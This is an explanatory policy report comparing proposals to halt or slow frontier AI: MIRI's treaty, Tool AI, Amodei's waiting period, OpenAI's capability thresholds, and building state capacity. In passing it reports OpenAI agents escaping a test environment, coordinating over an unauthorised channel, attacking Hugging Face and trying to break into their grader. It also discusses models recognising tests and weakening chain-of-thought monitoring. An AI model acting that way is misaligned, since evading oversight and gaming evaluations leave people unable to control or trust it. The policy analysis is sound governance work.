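| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
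| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exceptions such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ceiling is lower than the compute used to train many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could go on using those models, but developers couldn't train new ones on that scale. MIRI wants the ceiling this low to leave a margin for better methods, which get more capability out of the same compute.

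Developers could evade the limits by training in secret, so states would also register chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all hobbyists would stay below the limit. Sixteen H100s could complete a 10²² run in about a week but would need two years for a 10²⁴ run. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, while inspectors checked that nobody was using them for forbidden training. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitoring of new chips would begin as they left the factory.

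The timetable looks optimistic. The treaty text gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but in its own appendix MIRI expects the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to last two years.

The limits on research are meant to keep the limits on compute effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone with 16 unmonitored chips could then train it in a week. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would remain legal.

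If a member breaks the rules or a non-member builds forbidden systems, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Members would promise not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, and the attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. MIRI cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. This last resort is much the same as in the Threat of Sabotage, but with agreed rules about when to use it. The rules might prevent some misunderstandings, but a country outside the agreement would not have promised to refrain from retaliating.

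A member could leave the agreement with a year's notice. It would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and the other members could still act against it after it left. A government might hesitate to sign on those terms. MIRI admits that the political will doesn't exist and sketches a gradual route that begins with joint declarations and exchanges of information.

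MIRI's draft allows people to keep running existing models, which has become a bigger problem since MIRI wrote it. MIRI judged that models as of August 2025 weren't obviously able to do much towards building superintelligence just by running. Since then, OpenAI's agents have begun to finish a good share of the company's shorter research tasks. As Scher and colleagues warned, once models can do a substantial part of AI research, governments have to control how people use them as well as how developers train them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. A halt that began today would probably need tighter rules than those in the draft.

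### What people could still build

A halt on superintelligence needn't stop AI altogether. Aguirre argues in the *Engineering the future* chapter of *Keep the Future Human* that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high capability in one system. He would keep any system with all three off limits, at least for now, and encourage people to build what he calls Tool AI instead.

A system with only one of the properties is the least troubling. An automatic auction bidder, for example, acts on its own but can do little else. Systems with two are more useful and need more care. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one narrow task and was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Developers could also combine several limited systems into a larger one, as long as people could understand how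 the parts worked together.

Aguirre wants stronger control over AI systems than companies offer today. People would make the important decisions, and where a system acted alone, its developer would have to state the probability of a failure and justify that estimate, ideally with a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can prove such properties of short programs. Aguirre hopes that AI will help extend the method to much larger ones, and calls this goal very ambitious.

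He thinks people would lose surprisingly little, because doctors and scientists with good tools could achieve most of the benefits expected from AGI. But cures for some diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". Tool AI would still displace many workers and make scams easier. He gives "a clear...maybe" on whether society could manage even these systems.

The boundary may be hard to maintain. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. Companies already sell agents with some measure of all three, so his line would forbid what the industry is now building towards. Still, his proposal addresses the complaint that a halt means giving up on AI. If tools can deliver most of the benefits, a halt that lasts too long would also do much less harm than it would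 if every cure had to wait for AGI.

### Could a halt ever end?

Critics worry that nobody would ever meet the conditions for lifting a halt. The treaty has no end date, and MIRI only suggests possible conditions. These include a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

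Consensus is the difficult condition to meet. If the hardest problems appear only in superintelligent systems, as MIRI believes, researchers may be unable to show that a method works without building the kind of system the halt forbids. Good theory might persuade researchers, but some experts would probably still object.

Scher and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason to prepare for a long halt. They write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that leaders can end it early if the problem turns out to be easier than they feared. They also don't trust the shortcut of having AI do the alignment research, because early AGIs might be too weak to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones might not be trying to help. Aguirre adds that almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits of AGI if people built it later, although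 those who die in the meantime could not.

The reply explains why a halt might need to be long, but not how it would end. A halt could legally be lifted, but under MIRI's rules, raising the compute limits permanently would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in place for reasons unrelated to safety. The halt might also collapse before anyone had solved the problem. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could one day suspect a secret project and have to choose between letting it win and leaving the agreement so they could build superintelligence themselves. A country that broke the agreement could move quickly with the chips it already had, which is why the draft lets the council cap chip production.

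### The cost to free inquiry

The limits on research go further than the limits on compute because they restrict what people may study and tell each other. Members couldn't fund, publish or teach prohibited research. US and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. The leading AI companies together employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them work on methods that could fall under the rules.

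Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary because better methods would otherwise defeat any limit on compute. They want the restrictions to be narrow and expect them to do negligible harm outside AI. They also cite precedents. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out independently.

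Neither precedent fits very well. The biologists restrained themselves voluntarily, and the nuclear rule has never had a clear test in the Supreme Court. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the courts could settle whether the law violated free speech. Nuclear weapons research also began inside secret government programmes, while companies and universities around the world already know most of what MIRI wants to contain.

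A wider fear is that a halt would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse powers to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people. That comparison assumes that someone would otherwise manage to build and control a superintelligence, which MIRI considers unlikely. For anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger, extinction is the stronger reason to accept limits on research. Others would be giving up some freedom of inquiry now to prevent a concentration of power that other laws might also prevent.

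## The case for slowing the frontier without stopping it

The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI share some of MIRI's fear of losing control of AI but reject its remedy. They want to keep building more capable models, but no faster than researchers can learn to make them safe. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

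### What Amodei asked for in September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Two developments convinced Amodei. AI had been improving much faster since around the summer, partly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026) reported that METR found about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

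Amodei was alarmed that the agents attacked targets nobody had given them and tried to break into the system grading them. Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

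He thinks a fairly short delay would help a lot. He writes that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. According to his essay, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. In its case for a halt, MIRI doubts that lessons from current models will carry over to superintelligence.

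Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with almost as much access as an employee. They would check how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave, and publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.

Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, so the US government would have to grant them an exemption. Amodei wants companies to start on voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time to pass.

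Third, the United States and other democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, especially China. Amodei suggested an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement and compared it to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. He thought such a limit was only just possible. Meanwhile, the democracies would keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China and protect their models against theft. He said American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown in the United States alone would soon erase that lead unless export controls also slowed China.

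Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan.

### The five principles for a law

Amodei had already asked for legislation in June. He wanted qualified outsiders to test the most capable models, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw any that posed unacceptable risks. He took the Federal Aviation Administration as his example, since aircraft have to pass technical inspections, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. His November outline goes further. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls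 for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarise its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it, and tell the public about serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government bodies or licensed independent organisations test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a model that it considers unsafe.
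3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law requires every frontier developer to admit them, much as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff.
4. **A speed limit.** Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Developers have to meet safety standards before they go further, and authorities can stop the training or use of an extremely capable model that falls short.

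The rules on internal use fill a large gap, because a law that covered only commercial releases would not apply to a model that a company kept to itself. The company could still use that model to build a more capable one, or lose control of it. Amodei also argues that self-regulation isn't enough even if most companies behave well, because one careless company can endanger everyone. He cites aviation and medicines as industries where governments already accept this argument.

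### How the waiting period would work

During the wait, a company couldn't use the new model to make future frontier models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes this as a way to slow recursive self-improvement. Safety and alignment testing would be exempt, though Amodei wants the exemption to be narrow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, says a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on itself.

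Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. When an atom in the fuel splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Control rods absorb some of these neutrons, so the reaction continues without growing out of control. With the wait, each model could still help build the next, but only after people had time to study it.

The comparison is a good one because the rule would slow companies most when the loop was running fastest. Suppose a company takes six months to get from one model to the next. A 75-day wait would lengthen that by about two-fifths at most, and probably by less, because staff could keep working with older models. If AI cut the six months to one, the same wait could make each cycle three and a half times as long. Even if development took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, a 60-day wait about six, and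 a 14-day wait about 26.

The wait limits how often models can improve their successors, but not how large each improvement can be. One very large jump could be more dangerous than several small ones. The agency's power to extend the wait would help if its staff recognised the jump in time.

Lawmakers would also have to settle some awkward details. Companies update models continually, so the law would need to define when an update counts as a new model. Safety work and capability work overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better researcher. If a company could sell a model during the wait, a rival might buy access and use the model for its own AI research, so the rule would have to bind customers too. Embedded evaluators could catch some evasion inside a company, but they wouldn't see what its customers were doing.

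### Why Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps

MIRI's draft treaty limits the number of operations used in training. Anthropic's June framework would instead base rules on what a model can do, because a fixed cap would grow weaker every year as better methods lower the compute needed for a given level of ability.

Capability thresholds also fit Amodei's belief that the danger depends on how developers build and protect a system. A compute cap bans large models and allows small ones, regardless of how carefully developers build or protect them. Capability thresholds let developers with better safeguards build more capable systems.

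The drawback of limits based on capability is that inspectors can test a model's abilities only once it exists, whereas they can count chips before training starts. By then someone could steal the model, or it could already have caused harm inside the company. MIRI chose compute for this reason. Amodei's risk assessments before training would help only as far as developers' forecasts are accurate. A law could use both measures, selecting models for inspection by compute and basing what happens next on their capabilities.

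### OpenAI's evolving limits

In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for "extreme caution" and supported voluntary slowdowns until companies had common safety standards. On 22 November, OpenAI published his more definite proposal that developers agree on a first limit to their models' capabilities and on what they must achieve before anyone goes past it.

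Pachocki's argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. Developers have found that as a model's predictions improve, it gains abilities that nobody designed. OpenAI had tested its models on unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model that was better at prediction, groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a similar rush of advances in pretraining methods as soon as 2027. AI would also speed up work on alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough for developers to make full use of those advances safely.

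Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research, because researchers can check a proof without running an expensive experiment. Pachocki accepts that AI research relies more on experiments, but replies that the field has often overlooked simple ideas for years.

He would set the limit using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and other measurements. He suggests that developers might first have to find, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects this monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

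Altman and Brockman turned the proposal into two principles in their statement of 30 November. The first is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would let these limits rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. For the first threshold, the test should be monitorability, meaning how far people can see and understand what a model is doing. It makes sense to start there, since developers who can't tell what a model is doing will struggle to show that any other safeguard works.

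The two principles could conflict. A developer might prove that its system was aligned and secure, which would satisfy the second, but the first would still hold the system back if people could no longer follow what it was doing. OpenAI's position is therefore stricter than a rule about safeguards alone. It is also harder to apply, because a perplexity score measures how well a model predicts text, not how far its intelligence exceeds a person's. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman says he expects monitorability and alignment to be the constraints at first, and calls how much smarter AI should become "a very deep question".

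### The two plans side by side

| | Amodei's plan | OpenAI's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Form | US federal law, with an international agreement to follow | Standards that frontier developers share |
| Who sets the limits | Congress and the authorities it empowers | Developers jointly, though society should decide how far AI may exceed people |
| What holds developers back | A 60 to 90 day wait after each new frontier model, and safety standards for extremely capable ones | Successive capability thresholds |
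| What lets them go on | Time, and meeting the standards | Proof of sufficient safeguards, beginning with monitorability |
| Who enforces it | Government, with help from licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| Still to settle | The capability metric and thresholds | The first limit, the monitoring milestone, who checks, and the penalty for a breach |

Congress could combine the plans by passing Amodei's law and using OpenAI's thresholds to decide when a developer has to stop and prove its safeguards work. OpenAI does not oppose legislation, and published a framework for federal regulation in June. But the November proposals would take effect only if Google, Meta, xAI and others joined, and OpenAI has not explained what would happen if one of them refused.

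### Where the ideas stand in Congress

Amodei has offered Congress an outline rather than a bill. The main dispute so far has been over preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. In 2025, Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax bill. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" and asked instead for a federal rule requiring developers to disclose how they test for and reduce serious risks. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

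More recent proposals would override state laws but offer some federal rules in return. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants people to keep their existing right to sue, so that a company that followed every safety rule could still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees, though he would accept a federal override on matters such as deepfakes and content labelling.

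The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June framework specified preemption of state law far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the institutions that would do the assessing. If Congress passed a law on that pattern, states could lose their powers immediately, while federal officials were still deciding what to measure.

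Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Casar dismissed Amodei's essay, saying, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which are meant to restrain China.

The November midterm elections improved the chances of some kind of law, because Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 (*Страх от загуба на контрол*, 2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says legislation may now be more likely, but points out that Trump can veto it. To override him, Congress would need two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. Democrats would also have to agree among themselves, and Casar and Sanders want much more than Amodei does. For now the administration relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence,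 a voluntary agreement with the leading companies.

### Would the rules protect the companies that proposed them?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argues that regulating frontier developers favors companies that can afford large legal teams, and would let today's leading companies write the rules and keep newcomers out. He adds that Amodei writes for pages about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off.

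Amodei is used to this accusation and mentions it in his September essay. Rules that apply only to the most capable models would not affect most start-ups, including companies like Argil that build products rather than frontier models. The waiting period might even help challengers. If it covered only models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's version does, a company catching up could use its new models immediately while the leader waited.

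The charge is stronger against other parts of the plan. A challenger that reached the frontier would have to pay for audits, security and evaluators before it had the leaders' revenue. An exemption from competition law would let the largest companies discuss limits on progress in private, and they might agree on limits that protect their profits. Congress could reduce this danger by keeping the exemption narrow and requiring the companies to publish their agreements. Le Pogam's point about officials also needs an answer, because an agency that can extend a wait or stop a training run could favour one company over another. Time limits on the agency's orders and a right of appeal to the courts would help.

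### Limits without numbers

OpenAI has not proposed a value for the first limit or a date by which companies should agree on one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman also don't name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen after a breach. According to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki's proposal similarly doesn't define the monitoring milestone or explain how to measure it.

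Pachocki gives a range of scores in which he expects further transformative abilities to appear, but he presents it as a forecast, not as the ceiling he wants. Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

This is defensible, because a limit chosen by one company would look like an attempt to hold back its rivals, and developers can't yet compare their scores reliably. OpenAI published its own scores first, despite the commercial cost, and Microsoft followed. But the proposal is urgent by Pachocki's own account. If AI could transform pretraining research in 2027, companies have perhaps a year to agree on a limit, and a limit is no use if they have already passed it. Without an outside judge, companies under competitive pressure could also keep raising "evolving" limits whenever they came close to them.

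Amodei's plan specifies 60 to 90 days and has a government to enforce it, but its capability thresholds are less definite. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prefers to evaluate capabilities but hasn't named a specific metric. He also doubts that the required reports and tests would have much force, because he thinks a developer could easily write a risk report that met the law without revealing much. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies may keep one document for the law and another that they actually follow.

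### Can safety keep up at any speed?

Both companies assume that safety research can keep up if development is slow enough. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones. But he finds no explanation of why Anthropic should be able to build far more capable systems safely, or how it would find out if it couldn't.

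A strict threshold makes the assumption less important. If no developer can show that its safeguards are sufficient, the slowdown becomes a halt at that level until one can. Amodei's promise to stop would no longer depend on Anthropic's own judgment. But the threshold works only if an unsafe model is unlikely to pass it, and Pachocki expects today's main methods of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve. He also expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only because it has noticed the test could pass every threshold.

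Mowshowitz also questions Amodei's reason for competing at all. Amodei says that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's example also draws others into the race to superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

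Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei said yes, his disagreement with MIRI would be mostly about politics, and a treaty that China could be trusted to keep might settle it. Mowshowitz suspects Amodei would say no. In that case, Amodei and MIRI disagree about whether people can build superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods, and a treaty would not settle that.

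## The case for building the power to act before deciding to use it

A government that tried to impose Amodei's or OpenAI's limits tomorrow would struggle. The companies hold most of the relevant information, few officials could interpret it, and existing laws give officials little power to act on it. A third camp wants to fix these problems first and decide later whether AI needs to slow down. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, call this strategy "radical optionality". Under it, governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well.

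The strategy rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do, what good or harm it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such large military as well as civilian uses will eventually need some government oversight.
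4. Governments need years to build the institutions that could provide it.

The fourth assumption explains the hurry. A government that waits for proof of danger will have only crude responses available when the proof arrives.

Winter and Bullock have some sympathy for people who would leave AI to the market. They say excessive regulation of nuclear power arguably cost hundreds of thousands of lives, because people kept breathing polluted air. But nobody wants private citizens to be free to buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might be as important militarily. They argue that people who think AI will never need new rules usually doubt, without saying so, that it will become that powerful.

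They also reject strict precaution, under which developers couldn't build a system until they had proved it safe. This would ban transformative AI for the foreseeable future and ignore the harm that regulation itself can do. They accept in theory that even a small chance of extinction could outweigh a large but finite benefit, but reply that AI might also prevent catastrophes and that research would continue in authoritarian states if democracies stopped. Beyond that, they rely on a rule of thumb that new technologies have usually done more good than harm. They admit the rule is rough. It is a poor guide here because societies survived to correct their mistakes with earlier technologies, and MIRI's central concern is that they might not survive this one.

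Supporters of a halt still have reason to back the plan, since much of it would also help to build MIRI's off switch. Winter and Bullock think a treaty against frontier AI development is a bad idea, and they point out that it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, while their own measures might.

### What each measure keeps possible

Some of the measures give officials information. Transparency rules make companies publish their safety plans, so that academics and campaigners can look for weaknesses. Reporting rules make companies send more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. With both, lawmakers can base any later law on evidence. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for the most advanced models, which Winter and Bullock say would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned it after Trump revoked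 the executive order behind it.

Audits let officials rely on what companies tell them, because an auditor checks whether a company's safety plan is good enough and whether the company follows it. Whistleblower protection helps officials learn about dangers that a company hides even from its auditors. California's law gives special protection to people who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job involves assessing or managing those risks. Winter and Bullock want Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also protect people who report a serious danger when nobody has broken the law. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and a company would probably break no law if it released a similar model without warning.

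Sharing information keeps a coordinated response possible. In an emergency, agencies and allied governments won't have time to work out who may see which secrets, so they need to set up channels for sharing them beforehand. British and American testing institutes already evaluate some models together. Companies also need clear guidance that they can exchange safety information without breaking competition law.

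Flexible rules let a government correct a mistake without passing another law. Winter and Bullock favour if-then commitments, which take effect only when a stated trigger occurs, and rules that require a company to reduce a risk but let it choose how. Winter and Bullock would also let an agency define which models count as frontier models, since a threshold written into a statute soon goes out of date.

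Government testing lets officials judge for themselves how dangerous a model is, and gives them practice in doing so. Winter and Bullock propose, as a first step, writing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) into law and funding it properly. IFP proposes expanding it to 184 staff and placing some of them inside frontier companies.

Developers need good security to keep the option of holding back a dangerous model. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model, so withholding it achieves much less if spies have already taken them. IFP says companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing weights, and it wants the government to build a prototype data centre that could. The research organisation RAND estimates that this would cost $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a full-scale version.

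All of this requires people who understand the technology, so Winter and Bullock rank hiring as the most important measure. AI companies can pay far more than governments, sometimes orders of magnitude more. Governments should still recruit more experts than they need today, and the United States could also keep a reserve of private-sector specialists to call on in an emergency.

Winter and Bullock argue that a measure would be worth paying for even if it had a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, because so much is at stake. This reasoning would justify almost anything with a small chance of helping, so it doesn't help a government decide what to do first. Experts and time in Congress are scarce, even if money is plentiful. By Winter and Bullock's own count, only 27 of the bills Congress passed in 2023 became law.

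### What the law already requires

Three American states have put parts of this programme into law. The laws' main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The laws define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws.

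| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Time allowed to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
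| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

All three shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Illinois also requires a quarterly summary of the risks from models that companies use internally. Lawyers disagree about when some of the Illinois duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027 as the start date for the whistleblower rules, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives January 2028.

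The European Union asks companies for more detail. Under the Code of Practice that puts the AI Act into effect for the most capable general-purpose models, companies write a safety and security framework and a separate report on how each model complies with it. Some of these documents go to the European AI Office, a regulator. EU whistleblower protection was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, but it generally doesn't cover dangers that break no EU law.

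The American laws have a large gap on automated AI research. IFP says neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Illinois law counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether a similar break-in would qualify.

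Two bills introduced in Congress last summer would help close the gap. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models shown to be capable of materially speeding up AI research. For now, the federal government relies on an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026), companies can voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release.

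### Tools for slowing down, without a slowdown

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July applied the same idea to the speed of AI research. They say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask only for the tools to slow the whole frontier, which they say the world lacks, and leave open when anyone should use them.

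That omission helped people with different views sign the same letter. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that the companies are in "a deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it. More cautiously, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, argued that the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, and that companies should start designing the mechanisms themselves. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

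IFP notes that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims, and tries to turn the letter's request into a policy. Under IFP's proposal, CAISI would consult companies and outside experts, then write guidelines on which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and what level of risk is unacceptable. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move staff and chips to safety research, defences against AI attacks, or wider use of existing models.

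People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on this approach now. Someone who thinks AI will never speed up its own development very much loses little by accepting a rule for what to do if it does. IFP also wants measures that impose little burden or are useful even if the danger never appears, and that don't penalise cautious companies and countries or create a regulator that people are likely to misuse.

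Cooperation with China takes longer to prepare. IFP thinks a reliable agreement made with today's technology would probably require large-scale inspections or closing data centres, so "pacing" could turn into a pause. Better methods of checking how a country uses its chips would allow a narrower deal, but by optimistic estimates only about 50 people in the world work on such methods. IFP proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to develop them. Meanwhile, the United States and China could write compatible guidelines and discuss which checks each would accept. Companies from both countries signed voluntary safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. IFP also wants to involve other countries that have AI institutes, because American and Chinese developers both use chips located abroad.

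None of this would commit either government to a slowdown. But the plan also calls for tighter chip controls and more spying on Chinese AI companies, to give the United States more time and a stronger negotiating position. China might reasonably conclude that the United States was preparing to win a race and was asking for talks to make that easier.

### Does having the power lead to using it?

Libertarians may fear that a government with the power to intervene will start to see reasons to use it everywhere. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and admit that they can't rule out abuse. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the regulators, and that collecting reports or hiring experts gives nobody the power to shut down a company. Bullock (2026) adds in *AI Frontiers* that companies may want a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action.

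State rules have grown. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its successor, SB 53, as "a very light-touch approach". Within ten months of SB 53 becoming law, New York had adopted a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents and Illinois had added audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's regulator can consider further reporting requirements without a new law, and that the companies pay for its office. Still, elected legislators voted for each of these laws. The growth shows that a modest law can lead to stricter ones, but not that regulators took powers they hadn't been given.

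Recent federal experience offers evidence for and against this approach. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the June order is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture", including secret tests run by the National Security Agency. A later administration could ask Congress to make that system compulsory. But Trump postponed a broader order he was due to sign on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that the final version imposes no licensing. Anyone worried about AI risk might therefore fear that the industry will persuade the government not to use the capacity it builds.

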